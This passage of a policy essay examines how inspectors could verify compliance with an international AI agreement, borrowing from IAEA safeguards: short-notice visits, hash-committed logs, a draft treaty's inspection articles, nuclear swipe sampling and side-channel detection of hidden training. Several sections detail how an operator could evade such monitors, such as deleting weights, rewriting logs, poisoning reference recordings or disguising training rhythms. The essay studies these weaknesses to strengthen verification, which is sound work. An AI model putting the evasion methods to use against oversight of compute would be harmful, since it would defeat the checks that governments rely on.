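The law also puts several kinds of information off limits unless the Protocol requires access to them, including financial, pricing and personnel data, patents, and research data. Production and shipment data remain open. This makes sense for a factory that produces centrifuge parts, since inspectors mainly want to know how many it made and where they went. At an AI company, "research data" could cover the training code, the measurements taken during a run and the log of experiments, which is most of what an inspector would come for. Chip-hours might count as production data, but a legal dispute over that could outlast the visit.

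### The same visit at a data center

Suppose an AI agreement adopts the Protocol's terms and adds a right to read logs. The inspectors want to visit a site like the one in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips in about 1,390 racks. The operator is secretly using 12,500 of the chips, or about 174 racks, to train an undeclared model.

An operator that receives notice of an inspection at 9 a.m. can stop a secret job within seconds and have the chips answering customers' questions a few minutes later. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can write to it at 3 terabytes per second, overwriting all of it takes about 0.03 seconds. Deleting the saved copies of the weights takes a little longer, and the operator can send them elsewhere first. If it encrypted them, it only has to destroy the key. Rewriting the log takes more care, but the operator has the rest of the day to do it.

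The racks are much harder to hide. A full one can weigh more than a ton, and workers have to disconnect it from power, cooling and the network before they can move it. To get 174 racks out by Tuesday morning, they would have to remove one about every eight minutes, day and night. The removal would also leave 174 gaps on the floor, and a satellite might well photograph the trucks carrying the racks away. The operator could probably hide a few racks this way, but not enough to matter much.

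A day's notice does little harm if inspectors are coming to count chips, but it defeats a visit meant to find out what the chips are doing. Two hours' notice, or even 15 minutes, would hardly be better, because the operator can stop the job before a guard finishes checking the inspectors' papers. The rule that the state should have a chance to explain first makes the problem worse, because asking the state about a suspicious workload alerts it before the inspectors arrive.

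The inspectors arrive at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, sign in and attend a safety briefing. They start with the evidence that could disappear soonest. They choose 300 chips at random and have the operator copy the contents of their memory to storage that stays on the site. At a gigabyte per second, each copy takes 80 seconds, and the 300 copies fill 24 terabytes. The inspectors also seal the storage systems that hold logs and saved weights. These steps preserve the site as it is on Tuesday morning, after the operator has prepared it for the inspection.

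The count begins at about 10:30. If a pair of inspectors needs three minutes per rack to compare serial numbers with the declaration, one pair would take about 70 hours to check the whole site, and ten pairs would take about seven hours. A smaller team could count the racks in every row and then open only some of them, choosing which ones after it is inside.

Meanwhile, other inspectors read the logs. They choose a few random hours from the past three months and ask what certain chips were doing then. They check the answers against records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, electricity meter readings and customer bills. To pass, a false log has to agree with all of these, but the operator keeps most of them and has had a day to make them match. The electricity company's records would be more valuable, because the operator can't edit them.

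Inspectors also interview staff. A night-shift technician may remember which racks overheated last week, or that a group of engineers told everyone to stay away from one hall. Deleting a file is much easier than making people forget what they saw or heard. But a state official may sit in on the interview, and the technician may keep quiet to protect their job or family.

A data center keeps running after inspectors' regular working hours end. If inspectors never visit between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m., an operator can limit its forbidden work to those 14 hours and still use more than half of the site's daily computing capacity for it.

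By the end of the visit, the inspectors know that the 100,000 chips are where they should be, but they may have learned nothing about the secret training run, even though it was running when they announced their visit.

### Records that must exist before the visit

Inspectors can get around this if the operator has to keep records as the work happens, because they can then check what was done before they arrived. Nuclear operators have had to keep such records for decades. The IAEA's 1965 safeguards rules, also reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, require accounting and operating records for the main nuclear facilities, kept for at least two years.

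At a data center, the operator must also be unable to rewrite the log. It could send the inspectorate a cryptographic hash of the latest entries every few minutes. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from its hash. If the inspectorate already holds last week's hashes, it can detect any later change to last week's log.

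A hash doesn't show that the original log was true, so the operator must also keep evidence that inspectors can test, such as copies of the weights from different stages of each declared run. The storage needed is reasonable. For a model with a trillion weights, saving a copy every day for two years would take about 1.5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and the chips at the imaginary site have 8 petabytes of memory between them. Saving everything needed to resume training would take several times more space, but storage is cheap compared with the chips. The copies could stay in the operator's building, since the inspectorate would need only their hashes until it decided to check one.

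The agreement should also require the operator, from the minute the notice arrives, to stop deleting data and to record the reason for ending any large job. Jobs often crash in data centers that follow the rules, so a single stop would not prove a violation. But if 12,500 chips all changed jobs one minute after the notice, inspectors would have reason to ask why. The secret run would already have left false or missing entries in the log, and the operator could no longer fix them.

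### The inspection articles of a draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest written version of such an inspection system, as part of a draft treaty. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for smaller runs above 10²² FLOP. Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

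Their draft provides for continuous verification of how these facilities use their chips, rather than relying on visits. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The operator might also have to declare its workloads and rerun some of them. If the available methods can't give enough assurance, the chips have to be switched off.

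That is a lot to ask of a private company, but the low threshold makes it hard to avoid. At the speeds used earlier, a site with 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reaches the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in about seven hours. An operator given 24 hours' notice could then start a forbidden run, finish it and delete the evidence before inspectors arrived.

Several of the draft's smaller rules would make a chip count more useful. Governments would register their chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so an operator couldn't explain an empty rack by claiming its chips had failed and been scrapped. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to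 get from an international airport to any declared cluster within 12 hours.

A separate procedure, the challenge inspection, covers suspected sites. It requires credible information about dangerous AI activities and is limited to 20 inspections a year in any one country. The country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. This would make it very hard to smuggle out racks, but data could still be sent out over a cable. The article on challenge inspections doesn't require anyone to preserve data during those 24 hours, and adding that duty would be an easy improvement.

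The bigger weakness is that an Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either government could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The IAEA's staff can also request complementary access without a vote. Perhaps neither power would sign a treaty without a veto, and the draft does allow them to keep investigating each other with their own intelligence services. Even so, the right to inspect is of little use if the suspected country can block the inspection.

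Existing audits of AI companies fall far short of short-notice access. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues divide audits into levels by how much assurance they provide, and they call the highest level, which includes short-notice inspections, not yet feasible. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about what governments could do if they wanted to, but they describe research on AI verification as nascent. They think chips that inspectors could reliably monitor remotely may need another two to five years of development, and they want people on site until then.

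### Managed access for weights, user data and military work

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access, which limits an inspection to keep information useful for making nuclear weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The limits must still allow the IAEA to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site.

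During the negotiations, Germany wanted to add classified information to the reasons for restricting access. The Netherlands objected that a state could then label anything as classified, and the committee left it out. A proposal to add "national security" failed for a similar reason. Under the final text, the state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but according to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA decides which activities are necessary.

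The Protocol doesn't explain how the two sides should work out these arrangements in 24 hours, let alone two hours. States may tell the IAEA in advance where they expect to need managed access, and in the field trials they did so without difficulty. At a data center, identifying these places in advance should probably be compulsory, because an argument over which screens to cover would give the operator still more time.

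Weights are a company's most valuable secret, and a single leaked copy would expose them. Inspectors rarely need to read them or take them away. They can check a saved copy against its hash, or watch a test being run on a machine that stays in the building. The draft agreement bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a facility where they are supervising a training run. But it also requires governments to hand over copies of a model in training if the treaty's technical body asks for them, and that body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Taken literally, this would send an American company's weights to China. The company would have reason to object, even though the draft's limits on training would make those weights less valuable than today's best.

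Inspectors could usually make do with the model name, time and token count of each request, without seeing what users wrote. But an operator can disguise part of a training run as inference, and inspectors might need the text of the requests to detect this. A program could read the text for them and report only whether it looks like training data. The inspectorate would have to trust that the operator hadn't tampered with the program, and the operator would have to trust that the program didn't leak anything.

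Military work is the hardest case. The American protocol has a national security exclusion, and section 8122 also preserves the government's right to limit access. An exclusion is much worse for an inspector than managed access, because the inspector gets no answer. A gap in American civilian inspections does limited damage because the United States already has nuclear weapons, but in an AI agreement, a government could move its forbidden training runs into a military data center.

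Scher and colleagues would instead allow different methods at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. They admit that this could hurt the agreement if other countries thought it unfair. Their proposal to limit network speed may suit military sites better. Training a large model puts heavy traffic on the network, so slow cables would prevent a military hall from training one but still let it run existing models. An inspector could examine the cables while everything else stayed covered, without needing to know what the models were for. Advances in distributed training could make slow cables ineffective as a limit.

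### When a refusal should count as a finding

For places other than nuclear sites and declared stocks of material, the Protocol lets a state say it is unable to provide access and offer an alternative, and the IAEA must hear the state's explanation before drawing a conclusion. A state can use these rules to delay inspectors, as Iran did for months in 2020. The contents of a chip's memory won't survive such a delay, though traces of uranium may. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify in advance which refusals inspectors should report as findings, whatever the inspectorate eventually concludes about the state.

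Inspectors could reasonably treat a refusal according to what the operator might be protecting. The number of racks in a hall is hardly a trade secret once the operator has declared it, so if the operator won't allow a count, inspectors should report that the same day. An operator has a good reason not to show them the model weights, so that refusal should become a finding only if the operator also turns down every substitute, such as a test on a sealed machine.

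The rule for missing records should be stricter, because only the operator could have kept them. The simplest rule is to treat unexplained chip-hours as forbidden training. If the log for 12,500 chips is missing for 30 days, inspectors would add about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the operator's account, enough to pass the European threshold. This would penalize an honest company that lost a disk, so the agreement would need some allowance for accidents. Losing one day of records for the same chips would add about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 4% of the European threshold but 43% of the limit in the draft agreement. With a limit that low, the allowance for lost data would have to be very small.

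## Environmental samples and the physical signals of computation

Inspectors can't rely only on records, because the operator writes most of them. At nuclear sites, some of the best independent evidence comes from dust. Handling uranium or plutonium releases particles too small to see, which settle on floors, ledges and equipment. An inspector can collect them by wiping a surface with a piece of cotton.

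### How a swipe sample works

The inspector wipes the surface with a clean cotton square about 10 cm wide and seals it in plastic bags to keep out dust from elsewhere. During the negotiations over the Protocol, Algeria proposed taking three samples each time: one for the IAEA, one for the state, and a spare in case someone contaminated a sample or disputed a result. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the IAEA's staff replied that inspectors already did this.

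The swipes go to an IAEA laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, where staff screen them and replace their labels with codes. Some then go to partner laboratories, and the IAEA lists 24 of these in 11 countries. The people measuring a swipe don't know which country it came from. The IAEA also mixes in swipes with known contents to check the laboratories' work. Brazil wanted each state to appoint someone to follow the analysis of its own samples, but it would have been hard to do this and keep the samples anonymous. The IAEA's staff doubted that Brazil's idea was feasible, and the committee didn't return to it.

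In bulk analysis, a laboratory measures all the uranium and plutonium on the swipe together, while in particle analysis it measures single particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across. An instrument fires a beam of ions at a particle, knocks atoms off it and sorts them by mass. Particle analysis can reveal small amounts of highly enriched uranium that a bulk average would hide. Suppose a swipe holds 10,000 particles of natural uranium, which is about 0.71% uranium-235, and 10 equally large particles enriched to 60%. The average is 0.77%, close to the natural level, but a laboratory that finds just one of the ten enriched particles knows that the swipe holds highly enriched uranium.

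The mix of isotopes (versions of an element with different masses) shows what people did to the material. Enrichment produces uranium with a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium has, and leaves behind waste with a lower share. Uranium-236 hardly exists in nature but forms in reactors, so a particle that contains it probably comes from used fuel that was reprocessed (dissolved to recover the uranium and plutonium). The share of plutonium-240 in plutonium grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor.

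Plutonium also contains a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemists remove nearly all the americium when they separate plutonium from used fuel, so the clock starts close to zero. After t years:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(t/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that a swipe can therefore reveal a facility's past activities as well as its current ones.

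### Sampling one place or a whole region

The sampling described so far is location-specific. Inspectors collect samples at or right next to a place the IAEA has named, to check for undeclared activity there. In wide-area sampling, they collect air, water, soil or plants at a set of places to draw a conclusion about a whole region. This could help them find a facility whose location they don't know.

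States were much less comfortable with wide-area sampling. Mexico called it excessive. China wanted it left out of the Protocol, arguing that nobody had yet shown that it worked and that it raised questions of security, confidentiality and cost. European governments wondered how useful it would be where borders are close together and a river may pass nuclear plants in several countries.

Germany found the compromise, which was to put wide-area sampling in a separate article. Under it, the IAEA can't use the technique until its Board has approved both the technique and the procedures, and the IAEA has consulted the state. If the state can't provide access to a location the IAEA has chosen, the state must make every reasonable effort to offer another. Belgium objected to a binding text whose consequences nobody could yet foresee. The IAEA's staff answered that this wording would avoid the need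 to amend the Protocol if the technology improved. In 2010, Rosenthal and colleagues still wrote of the Board's approval as a future event.

### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, in the spring of 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste, and took wipes from inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) gives the fullest account of what the laboratories found.

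Americium dating pointed to separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, rather than a single one. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel rods should have the same proportions of plutonium isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the finished product. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more radiation in the reactor than North Korea claimed, and so should have contained more plutonium.

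North Korea said that waste from a small 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how radiation levels varied inside the reactor. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the glove boxes.

The samples couldn't show how much plutonium was missing. If North Korea had secretly reprocessed more fuel from its small research reactor, the extra plutonium was a few tens of grams at most. If the fuel had come from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, it could have been several kilograms. Albright, drawing on intelligence as well as inspections, put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, a range that includes the 8 kg the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The inspectors wanted to see the two suspected waste stores because the waste might have shown how much was missing.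 They had already walked through one of them in September 1992 and seen an ordinary one-story building. Older satellite photographs showed that the building had two stories before someone piled earth around the lower one.

The samples also strengthened the IAEA's case for access. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records North Korea's complaint that the request relied on third-party information. The IAEA's team replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it couldn't ignore what it knew about the two sites.

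Two years later, North Korea kept the used fuel rods from its Yongbyon reactor but destroyed the evidence of where in the reactor each one had been. The fuel could have shown whether it had been there since 1986, as North Korea said, but only if inspectors knew the rods' positions. They asked to select a few hundred rods from specific positions. North Korea refused and unloaded the reactor around the clock. By early June 1994, nobody outside North Korea could tell where the rods had come from, and the IAEA said that it could no longer make the selection.

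### What makes a sample strong evidence

Four properties of the plutonium particles made the glove-box swipes hard to explain away. The particles were involuntary, since the work itself produced them. They were lasting, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so inspectors could arrive long after the work had ended. They were specific, because few innocent activities produce plutonium of three different ages. And they were hard to remove, because a cleaner would have to find millions of particles and a laboratory needs only a few.

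A uranium particle doesn't show who made it or where, and when inspectors found such particles in Iran, a dispute over their origin followed. Even with this limit, particles are much better evidence than a data-center inspector would have.

Computation also has physical side effects. Each operation on a chip switches transistors, which takes energy. The chip's current and power rise and fall with its work, nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and the changing currents give off electromagnetic waves. Training, unlike inference, includes a step that updates the model's weights. During this step the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so it usually draws less current for a moment.

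Training also takes about three times as much energy per token as inference, because it needs three times as many operations. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that an operator can spread that energy over time or train less, but can't train without using it. These signals are therefore involuntary, much like the dust that inspectors sample at nuclear sites.

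Physical signals are reliable evidence of what chips are computing only if the inspectorate takes the measurement itself. Chips have built-in sensors for power and temperature, but the operator's software reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could make up the readings or replay ones from a permitted job. An inspector's own probe on a power cable avoids this problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting on AI verification, also expects outside measurements to resist some kinds of manipulation better than reports from hardware inside the operator's building.

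The workshop summary adds that the picture from such sensors is coarse, which helps to protect commercial secrets. The level of detail depends on the sensor. Heat builds up and fades slowly, so a thermometer blurs together everything the chip did over many seconds. A fast electromagnetic probe records finer detail. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used electromagnetic signals to recover a model's design and even its weights, so an operator would have good reason to limit how fast a probe can record and who can see the data.

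### A signature check on one chip

An inspectorate can use such measurements in two ways. It can collect examples of training and of other work, and have a program learn to tell them apart. Or it can use a signature check, recording only the permitted work and flagging anything that looks different. A signature check doesn't require the inspectorate to guess how an operator might disguise training.

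*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check on one Nvidia H200, a data-center AI chip. A coil around the chip's power cable measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings all used a small language model with 168 million weights. The permitted activities were reading users' prompts, generating answers, and sitting idle.

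Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each one with 25 numbers, such as how the signal's strength was spread across frequencies. An algorithm learned what permitted work looks like from just under an hour of these windows. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and runs this process hundreds of times. An unusual window is separated from the others after only a few splits, so it gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold for too high a score so that 95% of the windows from a separate recording of permitted work fell below it.

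The check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows, including training under five kinds of disguise, although it had been given no examples of training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that looked at a new overlapping window every second and raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows were suspicious. On the test day, episodes of training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes were hidden among ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 episodes that the recording captured in full. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. For the other 141, the median delay before an alarm was 3.0 seconds.

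The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours, and the false alarm came during that time. The monitor watched the chip generate answers for less than half an hour. It raised no false alarms then, but so short a test can't rule out a rate as high as about six an hour. The test day included no separate recording of the chip reading prompts. Most chips in a commercial data center are busy most of the time, so the false alarm rate on busy chips matters most, and Kimpson collected the least data on it.

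An alarm also means only that the chip did something other than the declared work, which need not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI, and it flagged a run that computed corrections but discarded them all. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but doesn't establish a violation. An alarm is less specific than the glove-box swipes, but that may be acceptable if the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run.

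### When the reference recording is wrong

The recordings of permitted work have to come from the operator's own chips, so an operator could try to spoil them or might forget something by accident. Kimpson found that some mistakes are obvious and others are invisible.

When the recordings covered only the generation of answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle. That monitor would be useless, but inspectors would know it. In another case, idle time was missing from the examples the algorithm learned from but present in the recording that set the threshold. Idle windows then registered as abnormal, so the threshold rose enough to let them through, and training passed too. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have seen what looked like perfect compliance.

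This kind of failure is easy to cause on purpose. The threshold came from about 28 minutes of recordings, and adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss every window of the hidden run that was hardest to detect. Inspectors therefore have to control the chip while they make the recordings. They also need more than one session, because in a small additional test, recordings from a single day led the check to flag 29% of the same kind of permitted work on other days.

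Kimpson recommends testing the monitor from time to time with work that the inspectors know is training, much as the IAEA mixes known swipes in with the real ones. The test work has to resemble the training that an operator might hide, because the monitor that had stopped detecting the hardest case still caught more than 99% of ordinary training.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

Gargiulo and Kulp took the other approach, also with a current probe on one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 AI models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI, and trained a classifier to sort them into training, inference and everything else. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It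 caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip during a weight update raised this to at least 98%, but they designed the rule with that disguise in mind.

Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' built-in sensors, read once a second, and covered much more hardware. They tested nine models of Nvidia chip in 1,404 runs, which took about 117 chip-hours. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. In each of five rounds, they then invented new disguises and retrained the classifier. It caught every disguise it had been trained on. In the last round, they assumed the cheat knew exactly how the classifier worked, and the retrained version caught between 43% and 87% of that round's disguises that it hadn't been trained on.

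| Study | Signal | Hardware | What the program learned from | Main result | Hardest new disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson | Current, outside probe | One H200 | Permitted work only | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged | Every window flagged, but without the disguises that worked best elsewhere |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, outside probe | One H200 | Labeled training, inference and other work | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
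| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in readings | Nine chip models | Labeled training, inference and other work | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% |

The signature check has the best results in the table, but the comparison favors it because Kimpson's recordings did not include the type of disguise that had worked best against both classifiers, and none of the disguises were adapted to evade the check.

Kimpson did find one clear weakness in classifiers. Kimpson rebuilt the two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from their published data and applied them to the new recordings. The version trained on disguised workloads labeled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other version rarely made that mistake, but it completely missed one of the hidden runs. An inspectorate using a classifier developed elsewhere could not have known in advance which of these errors to expect.

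Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on readings that the operator can't forge, so they call for chips with tamper-resistant sensors, signed data and protected monitoring software. With such chips, their approach would need no extra probes, which would be a big advantage at a large site.

### From one chip to 100,000

Kimpson's false-alarm rate would overwhelm a real inspectorate. As an illustration, suppose that each of the 100,000 chips at the imaginary data center has its own monitor, with the same rate of one false alarm per 8.8 hours:

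100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

To limit the whole site to one false alarm a day, each chip could trigger one only about once every 270 years on average. Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work as training. At that rate, if none of the site's chips were training, about 3,000 would be wrongly flagged at any moment.

But inspectors don't have to respond to alarms from single chips, because a large training run uses thousands at once. If each false alarm lasted 10 seconds, only about 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving one at any given time. A hidden run on 12,500 chips would set off alarms on nearly all of those chips together. The inspectorate could ignore anything below, say, 200 simultaneous alarms and still find that run easily.

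This works as long as the false alarms are independent, but at a real site they often wouldn't be. A software update or a new version of a popular model could change the current of 50,000 chips in the same minute, even if they were all doing only declared work. The operator would have to declare such changes in advance, and the inspectors would have to record the new work before it started. Recording every chip for as long as Kimpson did would take less than an hour and a half, or about 0.2% of a month's capacity, if all the chips ran at the same time. It would be much harder to make sure that none of the 100,000 chips did anything else during the recording.

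### One meter for the whole building

An inspectorate could install far fewer sensors by measuring the power supply of a rack, a hall or the whole building. The chips in a large training run alternate in step between heavy computation and waiting for data from each other, roughly once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm. They used simulated power data because they had no measurements from a real facility. The rhythm drifts because one overheated chip or congested cable slows all the other chips, so a search for a fixed frequency soon loses it. They therefore used an algorithm, also used in sonar and gravitational-wave searches, that follows the most likely path of a drifting frequency. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs,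 with a false alarm in 1% of the five-minute observations. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

They also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The best one hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the model needed 93% to 267% more computation to get equally good. If the same held at the imaginary site, a secret run that would otherwise need 12,500 chips would need between about 24,000 and 46,000 to finish in the same time. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. So the signals are easier to remove than uranium particles, but removing them takes substantially more chips or time, which a government might accept if it wanted a forbidden model badly enough.

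The simulated training run used 90% of the peak power available for AI work. A run on an eighth of the chips would produce a much fainter rhythm on the building's main meter, so an inspectorate would probably want a meter for each hall or row. The method also detects any load with a similar rhythm, even if it isn't training. Reinforcement learning, which the simulated workloads didn't include, might give a weaker signal because so much of its time goes to inference.

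A power meter is much worse at measuring how much computation took place. The energy that one operation takes depends on the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers themselves, and the operator controls all of these. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers work out how much hidden computation a perfect meter could miss. Leaving aside uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, the limit set by energy is:

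hidden share of capacity = declared share × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose that declared work takes up 40% of a chip's capacity and uses between 0.8 and 1.0 units of energy per operation, and that hidden work could need as little as 0.5. The operator could do the declared work at 0.8 units per operation and use the energy saved for hidden computation equal to 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 16% of capacity, without causing an unusual meter reading.

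Measurements on the older Nvidia A100 showed that hidden work could reach 116% of the chip's top-speed capacity in the worst case, where every condition favors the cheat at once. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format runs faster than the declared work. An actual schedule of jobs hid 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under a set of restrictions that included letting inspectors rerun the declared work and observe the chip's settings. At the imaginary site, 5.9% of a month's top-speed capacity is still about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the European threshold.

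### Recording the signals while the work runs

The biggest difference from nuclear sampling is that none of these signals lasts. The current changes within a fraction of a second of the job ending, and the chip cools within minutes. An inspector who clamps a probe onto a cable learns only what the chip is doing at that moment, and the operator will have known about the inspection since the day before.

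Physical signals are therefore useful only if sensors are already installed and recording when the forbidden work happens. Such sensors are much more like the cameras and seals that nuclear inspectors leave behind than like swipe samples. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that a probe like theirs would probably require continuous monitoring on site. A data-center inspector would gain almost nothing from an agreement that copied the Protocol's right to take environmental samples but gave no right to install equipment permanently.

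Storing the recordings is fairly easy if the inspectorate is selective. Kimpson's raw signal for 100,000 chips would take up about 3.5 petabytes a day, at two bytes per measurement. Keeping only the 25 numbers for each five-second window would reduce that to about 170 gigabytes a day. A single building meter that takes 20 readings a second would produce only a few megabytes a day. The inspectorate could keep the raw signal for a week and the summaries for years.

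Inspectors could preserve the signals by recording them, and could protect the recordings in some of the same ways as swipe samples. The inspectorate could replace the site's name with a code, mix in recordings of known work and have several laboratories analyze them. It could also give the operator an identical copy, which is impossible with dust. But as North Korea's fuel rods showed, evidence loses its value when nobody can prove where it came from. Inspectors would need to know that each probe had stayed on the right cable throughout, and that the cable had always led to the same chips.

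### What remains after the work has ended

If nobody installed sensors in time, inspectors have to rely on the traces that computation leaves behind. Logs last, but the operator can rewrite them undetected unless the inspectorate already holds their hashes. Saved weights are very specific evidence, since an inspector can run the model and see what it does, but they are easy to delete.

Many storage drives count the total amount of data ever written to them, and deleting files doesn't lower the count. If a secret training run on a trillion-weight model saved a 12-terabyte copy of everything needed to resume it each hour, the copies would total about 25 petabytes over 87 days. At a site that claims to do only inference, an inspector could reasonably ask what all that data was. The counter wouldn't show whether it was a model or a film archive, and the operator could throw the drives away. Replacing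 them would be harder to hide if the declared inventory listed every drive by serial number, which is a good reason to include storage in it, as Krawec suggests.

The operator does not control the electricity company's records, but they are coarse. A typical billing meter records one figure every 15 minutes or every hour, so each figure is an average over hundreds or thousands of training steps. To detect the rhythm of training, Kimpson and colleagues needed a meter that averaged over no more than half a second.

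Inspectors can still use old electricity bills to detect some false logs. If each chip and its cooling use 1.2 kilowatts when busy and 0.4 when idle, then 12,500 chips that the operator logged as idle but used for training would add 10 megawatts to the site's demand. That is more than 8% of the site's full load, and it would appear on the bill for every month of the secret run. If the operator had logged the same chips as answering customers' questions, the bill would roughly match the logs.

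## Checking what a declared workload computed

An inspector can't tell from electricity bills whether an operator logged training as inference, so the inspector has to test the log entry, such as "this cluster served model M all week". The inspector can rerun some of the work, record network traffic, have the chips sign a report of the software they loaded, or ask for a mathematical proof that the declared computation was run. Engineers have partly built the tools for all four methods, but no government uses them to check another country's data centers.

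### Rerunning a sample of the replies

Recomputation means running part of a declared workload again to see whether it gives the declared result. For a week of inference, the operator would first commit to its records as the work happens. It hashes the model's weights and the code that runs the model. It also hashes each request's prompt, reply and random seed, a number that fixes the random choices the model makes when it picks words. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeating until a single short string remains, and gives the inspectorate only that string. The operator can later reveal one request and show that it was among those hashed, but can't alter any request without changing the string.

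Once the string has arrived and the operator can no longer change its records, the inspector picks requests at random. The operator loads the records for those requests, with the weights and code, onto a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks everything against the hashes, runs the prompts through the model again and compares the new replies with the recorded ones. The inspector learns only whether they match.

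Rerunning a sample of replies takes very little computation. Suppose the inspector picks 3,000 replies of about 1,000 tokens each, enough for a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1% of its replies. If the model uses 17 billion weights for each token, the rerun takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, or roughly four minutes of one chip's time at the speeds used earlier (though a large model needs several chips to hold it). Checking a reply is also faster than writing it, because a model has to write one token at a time, while a checker already has the text and can process all of it at once.

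Storing the records is affordable too. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a large company's inference servers produce around a terabyte of tokens a day, so two years of replies would take about 730 terabytes. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than storage. The log that Dean and Larsen propose includes a transcript of each inference job, except for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. Nobody can rerun those customers' requests, so an agreement would have to change the contracts or leave a gap where an operator could hide other work.

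A successful rerun shows that model M produces the replies in the log. It doesn't show which chips did the work, or whether they did anything else. An operator could serve the week's customers with 87,500 chips, log the work as using all 100,000, and still pass every test.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft describing a system for rival governments, suggests a partial remedy. An exact rerun reveals how many requests each chip processed at once and how the chips divided the work. An inspector could use this to estimate how busy the chips were and compare that with the hours in the log.

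### Why an honest rerun may not match

Chips round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add billions of numbers, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the chip is handling.

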